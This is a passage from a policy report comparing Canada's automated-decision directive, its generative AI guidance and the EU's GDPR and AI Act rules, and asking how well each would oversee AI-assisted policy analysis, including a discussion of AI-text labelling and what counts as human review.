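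The treatment of unknown answers is also questionable. A department that doesn't know an answer is instructed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on a risk question, a department that never investigated a possible harm gets the same score as one that ruled it out.

Some of the questions work well for the briefing tool. The department can explain why it wants to automate the work, who built the tool, whom it consulted and whether it keeps an audit trail. Other questions have no answer:

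- **The administrative decision.** The tool supports a choice about the rules, and no official is deciding a claim.
- **The clients subject to the decision.** Nobody is a client of the briefing, although everyone who might claim the benefit has an interest in it.
- **Duration and reversibility.** An official can correct the briefing in a minute, but a rule adopted because of it could last for years.
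- **Reasons for the client.** The tool gives reasons to the minister, and no applicant receives them.
- **Recourse.** Nobody can appeal against a briefing.

With these questions left blank, the briefing tool is rated Level I. A blank copy of an older open-source version of the form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, also shows Level 1, with a score of zero. The briefing tool scores low because there is no individual decision to assess, and the score does not measure how much harm a bad briefing could do.

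The department could instead answer the impact questions for the proposed rule change. If that added 44 points, the total would be 76, or 45%, which is Level II. The briefing would still rank below the screening tool, mainly because the data questions carry almost a third of the points and the briefing uses no health records. A questionnaire for policy analysis would need different questions, such as how much of the evidence a model selected, whether anyone opened the studies and how far the recommendation depends on them.

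### The guidance on generative AI

Officials who use generative AI tools for policy work have separate guidance in the Government of Canada's generative AI guide, updated in August 2026. They may brainstorm with the tools but should validate any output they use as evidence. They should make their own value judgements and shouldn't use the tools to recommend, make or interpret policy. The guide also advises them to form their own views before asking a tool for recommendations. This fits the experiment on healthier ingredients, in which people who had to answer first followed bad advice less often.

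Officials should tell their manager when they use a model in their work, including for a briefing note. If they tell readers, they should at least name the system and version. For example, an official who emails a director a summary could add a line at the end naming the tool and confirming that she checked the content.

The government partly followed this advice in a 2025 report for Prime Minister Mark Carney. According to The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation*, the report carried a note that officials had used an approved generative AI tool on its section about AI, and that people had reviewed and edited the output. The note explained that the tool had helped with plain language and brainstorming, which is more informative than a bare AI label, but the wording the newspaper quoted doesn't name the tool.

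The rules on checking are less consistent. The generative AI guide tells officials to compare output with trusted sources or ask a knowledgeable colleague to review it, and not to use material they can't confirm. It also tells them not to use generative AI when they need factual accuracy, which, read literally, would rule out its use for almost all policy analysis. The Government of Canada's *Generative AI in your daily work*, a short list of dos and don'ts released in October 2024 and updated in June 2025, rules out using generative AI for "legal and policy advice" and fact-checking. The ban on fact-checking goes too far for current models, which rejected most of the wrong claims in Zyskind's tests when they checked the cited papers separately. A better rule would forbid officials from relying on a model's check alone.

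Officials must document activities and decisions "of business value". The generative AI guide says that using a tool to draft documents or research information is more likely to produce transitory information, which officials may not need to document. A briefing could therefore have business value even if the prompts used to draft it do not.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives stricter advice for AI agents. Departments should log the tools an agent uses, its actions, the approvals people give, and the main inputs and outputs. The agent must not be able to alter the log, and a named person must answer for the results. Experts should also occasionally do the agent's task by hand and compare the results. An official who drafts an options paper in a long chat might therefore keep no record, while a colleague who gives the same task to an agent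 should keep a detailed log. Australia's test is based on the importance of the final document, so it would treat both cases alike.

The agent guide gives drafting policy options as an example of useful work. That doesn't strictly contradict the ban on recommending policy, because an agent can list options without recommending one. But which options it lists also matters, as the American airbag case showed.

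The directive and the guides also differ in force. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2023) said in a consultation that Treasury Board directives set mandatory requirements. Departments need a formal exception to avoid them, and under the 2023 text the Treasury Board could respond to breaches with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. The guides mostly offer advice. Some of their contents, such as the rules on privacy and access to information, are binding, but only because other laws and directives require them. Naming the model or asking a colleague to check a briefing's sources is only a best practice.

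### Whether the directive works

Public evidence on this is thin, partly because it is hard to know which systems should have an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that the government had published a first register of its AI systems by late November 2025. It compiled the register from published assessments, freedom-of-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions, records of personal data holdings and an inventory of services. Evidently the published assessments did not cover all the AI in use. That doesn't prove that departments broke the rules, because many AI tools are out of scope. But as with Britain's transparency records, the number of assessments means little unless we also know how many systems need one.

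Another weakness is that departments score their own systems. The assistant deputy minister who runs a programme is normally responsible for the assessment, and under the 2024 proposals would also approve the system at Levels I and II. An official who wants the tool has some incentive to give answers that keep the score low. The proposals would have peer reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system, which should help from Level II upwards. But a system wrongly scored at Level I gets no peer review, so a low score can remove the main outside check on its own accuracy. The Secretariat also proposed that, before launching a system, departments send it a summary of how the system meets the directive, which would give it a chance to notice a suspicious score.

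Peer review developed slowly. The Government of Canada released its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* in January 2025, almost five years after departments had to start complying with the directive. One of the guide's aims is to make reviews more consistent, which suggests that earlier ones varied.

The government amended the directive in 2021, 2023 and 2025, but it has been less ready to measure the results. It consulted more than 30 groups, including universities, unions and civil society organisations, for the third review, which led to the 2023 amendments. These widened the directive's scope and added measures on bias testing, explanation and peer review. The officials who run the questionnaire call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

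In an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, questions about the system and the algorithm accounted for 6 of 126 risk points, or about 5%. They now account for 32 of 169, or 19%. This makes the assessment more sensitive to how the software works, but scores from different years aren't directly comparable.

AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for continuous monitoring, more human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The group compared these safeguards to those in nuclear power and aviation. In its account of the June 2025 amendments, the government mentions better testing and monitoring and more accountability for senior officials, but not safety cases. Aviation-style rules would be excessive for a tool that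 sorts permit applications, though the case for them is stronger at Level IV.

### Which duties would work for policy analysis

The table compares the directive's main duties with what a department could require for policy analysis.

| Duty | Decision about a person | Policy analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling by impact | The score reflects the effect on clients and the sensitivity of the data | Works if the score reflects the policy's effects and how much the analysis relies on AI |
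| Publication | The assessment appears before launch | Works, although confidential advice may have to wait until after the decision |
| Peer review | Experts examine the system | Works if experts examine the analysis itself |
| Records | Decisions, complaints and overrides | Sources, important prompts and edits |
| Approval | A senior official approves the system | A named official approves the paper |
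| Final human decision | An officer decides the case | Already happens, because the minister decides |
| Notice | The client learns that software played a part | No particular person to notify, only the public |
| Explanation | A refused client learns why | Published reasons for the policy |
| Appeal | The client can challenge the decision | No equivalent for individuals |

Scaling oversight by impact is the most useful idea to borrow, because it lets a department check important work thoroughly without burdening the rest. The Aqua Book takes a similar approach, but leaves the level of risk to professional judgement. A published score would let outsiders question that judgement. The score should depend on what the model did as well as on the subject. Using a model to correct the spelling in a paper on pension reform carries little risk, even though the reform affects millions of people.

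Peer review needs more adaptation. Under the directive, experts review a system before launch. This makes sense because the same software will handle thousands of similar cases. Experts would learn much less about any one briefing by reviewing a general chatbot. The chatbot might summarise most studies well and still misdescribe the one the recommendation depends on, so an expert would have to read that briefing and check it against its main sources.

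The rule that a person must make the final decision adds almost nothing for policy analysis, because ministers already do this, often without seeing the evidence. South Africa's Cabinet approved an AI policy that contained invented references. A requirement that someone check the evidence before it reaches the minister is more useful.

Notice and appeal don't transfer to policy analysis because they are rights of a person whose case is being decided. A department can tell the public that a model helped with an analysis, but nobody can appeal a briefing as they could a decision in their own case. As in American rulemaking, public consultation is only a partial substitute.

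### Lighter rules for work that can affect more people

A flawed analysis can harm far more people than a flawed decision, so the lighter rules for analysis seem odd. Suppose the screening tool leads officers to wrongly refuse 1,000 of 50,000 applicants in a year. Each receives reasons and can appeal, and if half win their appeals, 500 still go without the benefit. Now suppose the briefing misdescribes a study, and the minister tightens a rule in response, so 40,000 people lose the benefit. They are unlikely to win an appeal by showing that the briefing was wrong, because the officers applied the new rule correctly.

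One reply is that most errors in a briefing change nothing, because a colleague may catch the mistake or the minister may have wanted to tighten the rule anyway. If the misdescribed study had a 1% chance of changing the decision, the expected number of people harmed would be 400, fewer than the 500 harmed by the screening tool. At 3%, it would be 1,200. Nobody knows the true probability, but it must be higher when the recommendation depends on a single unchecked claim.

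Another reply is that a person whose claim the government refuses deserves a hearing even if few others are affected, whereas people who object to a general policy can campaign and vote against it. This is a good reason to reserve individual appeals for individual decisions, but it doesn't justify weaker checks on evidence, because voters can't easily object to a misdescribed study if they never see the briefing.

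The objection is therefore right about important analysis, but it doesn't justify putting every briefing through 106 questions. Most briefings don't affect thousands of people, and officials would soon answer the questions carelessly. A short test would be enough to pick out the papers that need closer review. If a proposal would affect many people in ways that are hard to reverse, and the case for it depends on material that a model found or wrote, an outside expert should check the main sources before the minister decides. The department could then publish the expert's review alongside the decision.

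## European Union law on automated decisions and AI-written text

Canada's directive gives a policy briefing a low score because no individual's case depends on it, and European Union data protection law has a similar limit. But one rule in the EU's AI Act covers published policy analysis even if nobody can show that it affected them personally. Since August 2026, organisations have had to label some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so the rule's reach depends largely on what counts as a review.

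### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

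An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having software calculate a score and leaving the decision to somebody else. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The company told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but cited trade secrecy when she asked for the factors and their weights. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

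The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The National Law Review reports that the CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument that any harm came from the lender's independent choice. More broadly, the ruling means that a step taken to prepare a decision can itself be an automated decision, according to the data protection lawyers Lölfing and Boardman in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

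The court did not set a threshold for drawing strongly on a score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 60 would be harder to classify.

### Whether the reasoning could reach a minister's briefing

If a model ranks four options for speed limits and the minister adopts the first without looking at the evidence, the minister has drawn strongly on the ranking in the ordinary sense. The minister can't explain the ranking, and the model's supplier knows nothing about the briefing, so there is a similar gap in explanation. In the American humanities case, McMahon likewise asked who had really chosen the grants, rather than stopping at the official whose name was on the letters.

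But Article 22 would not apply to the speed limit. The article protects a "data subject", an identifiable person whose data someone is processing, and the decision has to affect that person in particular. If the model used thousands of hospital records to estimate injuries, other parts of the GDPR would govern how the ministry handled them, but the new limit still wouldn't be a decision about any of those patients.

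Some briefings concern one person. If a model reads a file and recommends that a minister revoke someone's citizenship, and the minister routinely follows such recommendations, the person affected could plausibly rely on the SCHUFA ruling. The argument would be weaker if the model only summarised the file and the minister weighed the summary against other advice.

Analysis can also shape a rule that software later applies to individuals. Suppose an evidence review finds that people who often move house are more likely to be overpaid benefits, and a ministry adds house moves to its fraud score. Article 22 could cover each claimant's score, but not the review that led the ministry to add the factor. A claimant might learn that moving house had counted against her and still have no right under the GDPR to find out whether the review was sound.

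Extending Article 22 to policy would work badly, because every driver could then demand human intervention over a speed limit. The ruling is more useful for its focus on what determined the outcome, regardless of who formally made the decision. If ministers adopt a model's first choice in 19 submissions out of 20, a department has reason to check the rankings as carefully as a decision. Ministers may be adopting the first choice because the rankings are good, and officials could learn more by sometimes giving them the same options unranked.

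The EU may yet change the article. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a separate package with amendments to the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to what they are for. It puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include those used for purposes listed in its Annex III. Three of its articles resemble the requirements for an audit trail and sign-off:

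- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works.
- **Article 14** requires the provider, the organisation that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of.
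- **Article 26** applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them so.

These duties would help only partly with policy analysis. In the speed-limit example, the motoring group disputed the injury figure six months after the decision, when a ministry that kept logs for only the minimum period might already have deleted them. The logs also need not link each claim to a source. Experiments on training and warnings suggest that awareness of automation bias does not by itself make people good at catching errors.

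Most policy analysis is outside Annex III, which mainly covers systems that affect particular people. The table compares some listed uses with similar policy work that isn't listed.

| Field | High-risk use | Policy work outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | Assessing whether a person qualifies | Reviewing evidence on whether to tighten the rules |
| Road traffic | Acting as a safety component in traffic management | Advising on a speed limit |
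| Asylum | Helping officials examine a person's application | Forecasting the effects of a new asylum law |
| Justice | Helping a judge research the law and apply it to a case | Helping a ministry research the law in order to change it |

The limit is clearest in the last row, where the judge's tool is high-risk and the ministry's isn't, even though the ministry's tool could misread a statute and lead to a law that binds everyone. Parliaments often rely on the ministry's own analysis, which weakens one defence of the distinction, that a parliament will debate the new law before it takes effect.

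Under an exception to Annex III, a system used for a listed purpose can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and only does a preparatory task, such as translating or indexing files. The exception never covers systems that profile people, and a credit score is a form of profiling. This limits its conflict with the SCHUFA ruling, which treated a preparatory step as the decision.

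### What applies after the 2026 changes

The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) cites delays to the technical standards and to the national bodies that would check compliance among the reasons. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. For high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

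The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* applies the high-risk duties to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits ministry could therefore keep using an unchanged scoring tool for more than three and a half years before the Act's rules on logs and oversight apply to it, although the GDPR already applies.

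| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Effect on policy analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | None unless there is a decision about a person |
| AI Act, Article 4 (staff knowledge of AI) | In force, but weaker since July | Covers ministries that use AI |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | From December 2027 for Annex III systems | Will rarely apply |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) (machine-readable marks) | In force, since 2 December for older systems | Falls on the provider of the model |
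| AI Act, Article 50(4) (visible labels) | In force since 2 August | Covers published text on matters of public interest |

The July changes weakened Article 4 by replacing a duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI with a duty to take measures that support their learning. A ministry can meet the new duty by offering a course, even if some of its analysts learn little from it.

### Which texts need a label

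Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". This duty does not apply where the law authorises the use of AI to detect or prosecute crime. The main exception applies only if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

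The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, so a document on a ministry's internal network doesn't count. Matters of public interest include public administration, public health and any economic or scientific development that might be debated. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the article means.

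The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the label, which must show the letters "AI" where readers will notice them without clicking, for example near the headline. The Commission offers free icons marked "generated" and "modified", and a deployer may label only the part of a text that AI wrote or changed. The label doesn't have to name the model, the prompt or the sources. Independent experts drafted the code, and joining it is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission's web page for the code.

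A deployer that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so in some countries a ministry may face little or no fine.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the labelling rule can complain to the national authority that supervises it, without showing personal harm. Few people who object to a policy paper have a comparable right, as the American rules on who can sue show. But the complaint concerns only the missing label, so the authority can't order the ministry to correct a misdescribed study or reconsider the policy.

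### What counts as human review

In its guidelines, the European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance of a text by someone with relevant knowledge and judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. This includes making sure its sources are trustworthy.

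Several common practices are therefore not enough:

- checking only spelling, grammar or format
- having an editorial policy that nobody applied to the text
- having another AI system review the text
- giving quick approval without engaging with the content

If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after sign-off, the exception no longer applies. Suppose an expert checks a ministry's evidence review, and a press officer then asks a chatbot to shorten the summary. The ministry must either have a person review the new summary or label it. The rule is sensible, since Deloitte traced the errors in its Australian report to similar late AI edits.

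One of the Commission's examples is less demanding. It accepts AI-generated public safety warnings if a public official has approved them and the relevant agency takes responsibility, but it doesn't mention the official checking any facts. Given the definition, "approved" presumably means approved after a proper review, but a ministry could cite the example on its own to justify skipping that review. Storm warnings are also urgent and only a few lines long, so approving one is a poor model for approving an 80-page evidence review.

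The law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* describes the Commission's standard for review as a high bar and advises publishers that they will need documented workflows with named responsibility. The code requires less documentation than that might suggest. Signatories outside the media must have a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review, and must publish contact details for whoever is responsible. They don't have to document the review of individual texts.

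### Labelling a ministry's evidence review

If a European transport ministry uses a model to draft its evidence review on residential speed limits and publishes the review during a consultation, the ministry is the deployer. Because the review is public and meant to inform people about a matter of public interest, it needs a label unless somebody with relevant knowledge has checked its facts and the ministry accepts editorial responsibility.

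Other documents in the same process could fall entirely outside the rule. The submission to the minister isn't published, so it needs no label even if a model wrote every word. If the ministry later releases it in response to an information request, officials could argue that its purpose was to advise the minister, not to inform the public.

The rule is harder to apply to a consultant's report. The better reading is that a consultant who knows a report is meant for publication is helping to inform the public, and so should label it or have it reviewed. But a ministry could use two of the Commission's points to justify publishing a report like Deloitte's without a label. The Commission says the rule doesn't cover a consultant's AI-altered advice to a client on complying with legislation, because that advice isn't meant for the public. It also says a company that commissions an advertisement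 isn't the deployer if it has no control over how the agency uses AI. A ministry can avoid this dispute by requiring labelling or review in the contract.

On the Commission's reading, a nominal review is not enough to qualify for the exception and leave out the label. The many approvals that South Africa's draft AI policy received would not have justified omitting a label under the EU rule, because the exception also requires somebody to check the facts.

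A nominal review would be hard to detect. A supervisor who asks about the speed-limit review might receive a sound policy, the name of a director and an assurance that an expert read the draft. If the ministry followed the code and kept no record of the individual review, the supervisor would have little evidence to contradict that assurance. Even a false citation wouldn't prove that the review was nominal, because careful reviewers also miss errors.

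The rule also gives ministries a reason to claim the exception. Since only unreviewed text needs a label, informed readers can infer from a label that nobody responsible has properly checked the document, which few ministries would want to admit. Suppose ministries publish 100 evidence reviews, 40 written without AI and 60 with it. Of the 60, experts properly check 40, officials merely skim 15 and leave them unlabelled, and the other 5 carry a label. Of the 95 unlabelled reviews, 15, or about one in six, should have had a label. Only 5 of the 20 AI-written reviews that nobody checked properly are labelled.

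There is still a good case for the exception. A real fact-check helps readers more than an icon does, and ministries would have less reason to carry one out if they had to label the text anyway. The Commission also accepts in the code that labels are meant to tell people about a text's artificial origin, not whether they can trust it.

A ministry that relies on the exception could fix this weakness without labelling everything by publishing a line that names the reviewer and says what they checked, such as "Two analysts opened all 48 sources and checked the injury figures". The code allows signatories to record such details but doesn't require them to. Writing the line would take a few minutes after the review, and a false statement would be much riskier for an official than a missing icon.

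### The Commission's own staff

In internal guidelines issued in 2023, the Commission told staff using public chatbots not to enter personal data or unpublished information, to check answers for errors and bias, and never to copy output directly into public documents. The ban on copying is stricter than Article 50(4), which allows AI-written text after a proper review. But the ban doesn't clearly cover an official who uses a chatbot to find a source and then writes the sentence herself.

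The Commission has since built its own tool, GPT@EC, which other EU bodies can use. These include the European Ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints about EU institutions. The office's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025) makes staff fully responsible for what they do with the tool and prohibits using it to make decisions.

In November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission's use of generative AI in public documents. RTÉ reports that the complaint concerned the Commission's reply to a request for documents, and that at least one link in the reply came from ChatGPT. The ICCL argued that chatbots sometimes give wrong answers, that EU institutions have a duty to provide accurate information, and that public bodies should always disclose their use of such tools in public documents.

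The ChatGPT link, like the links in the American children's health report, shows only that someone used the chatbot, not whether the official read the page. The labelling rule in Article 50(4) would probably not have covered the reply even if it had been in force, because the Commission was answering one request and a link isn't a generated passage. The ICCL's demand therefore goes well beyond that rule.

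The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. In spring 2026 she described three continuing AI inquiries, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They concern how the Commission develops AI standards, the use of AI by outside experts who assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and one of its codes. None is about the ChatGPT link. Even if the Ombudsman ruled for the ICCL, she couldn't compel the Commission to follow her recommendations.

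Her predecessor, O'Reilly (2024), had already raised the wider issue in March 2024, when she asked the Commission how its AI tools would analyse public feedback, manage competition cases and support complaint handling, and how they would help people make decisions. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *European Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability*, she later suggested that the Commission consider telling people when it had used AI to prepare a reply, and what kind of help the AI had given.

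In the ICCL's case, a note that ChatGPT had found a link and an official had opened it would have told the reader much more than an "AI" icon. For larger documents, the Commission must now follow the labelling rule it interprets for everyone else. If it publishes an AI-drafted impact assessment with neither a label nor a proper review, the European Data Protection Supervisor, a separate EU body, can investigate and fine it up to €750,000.
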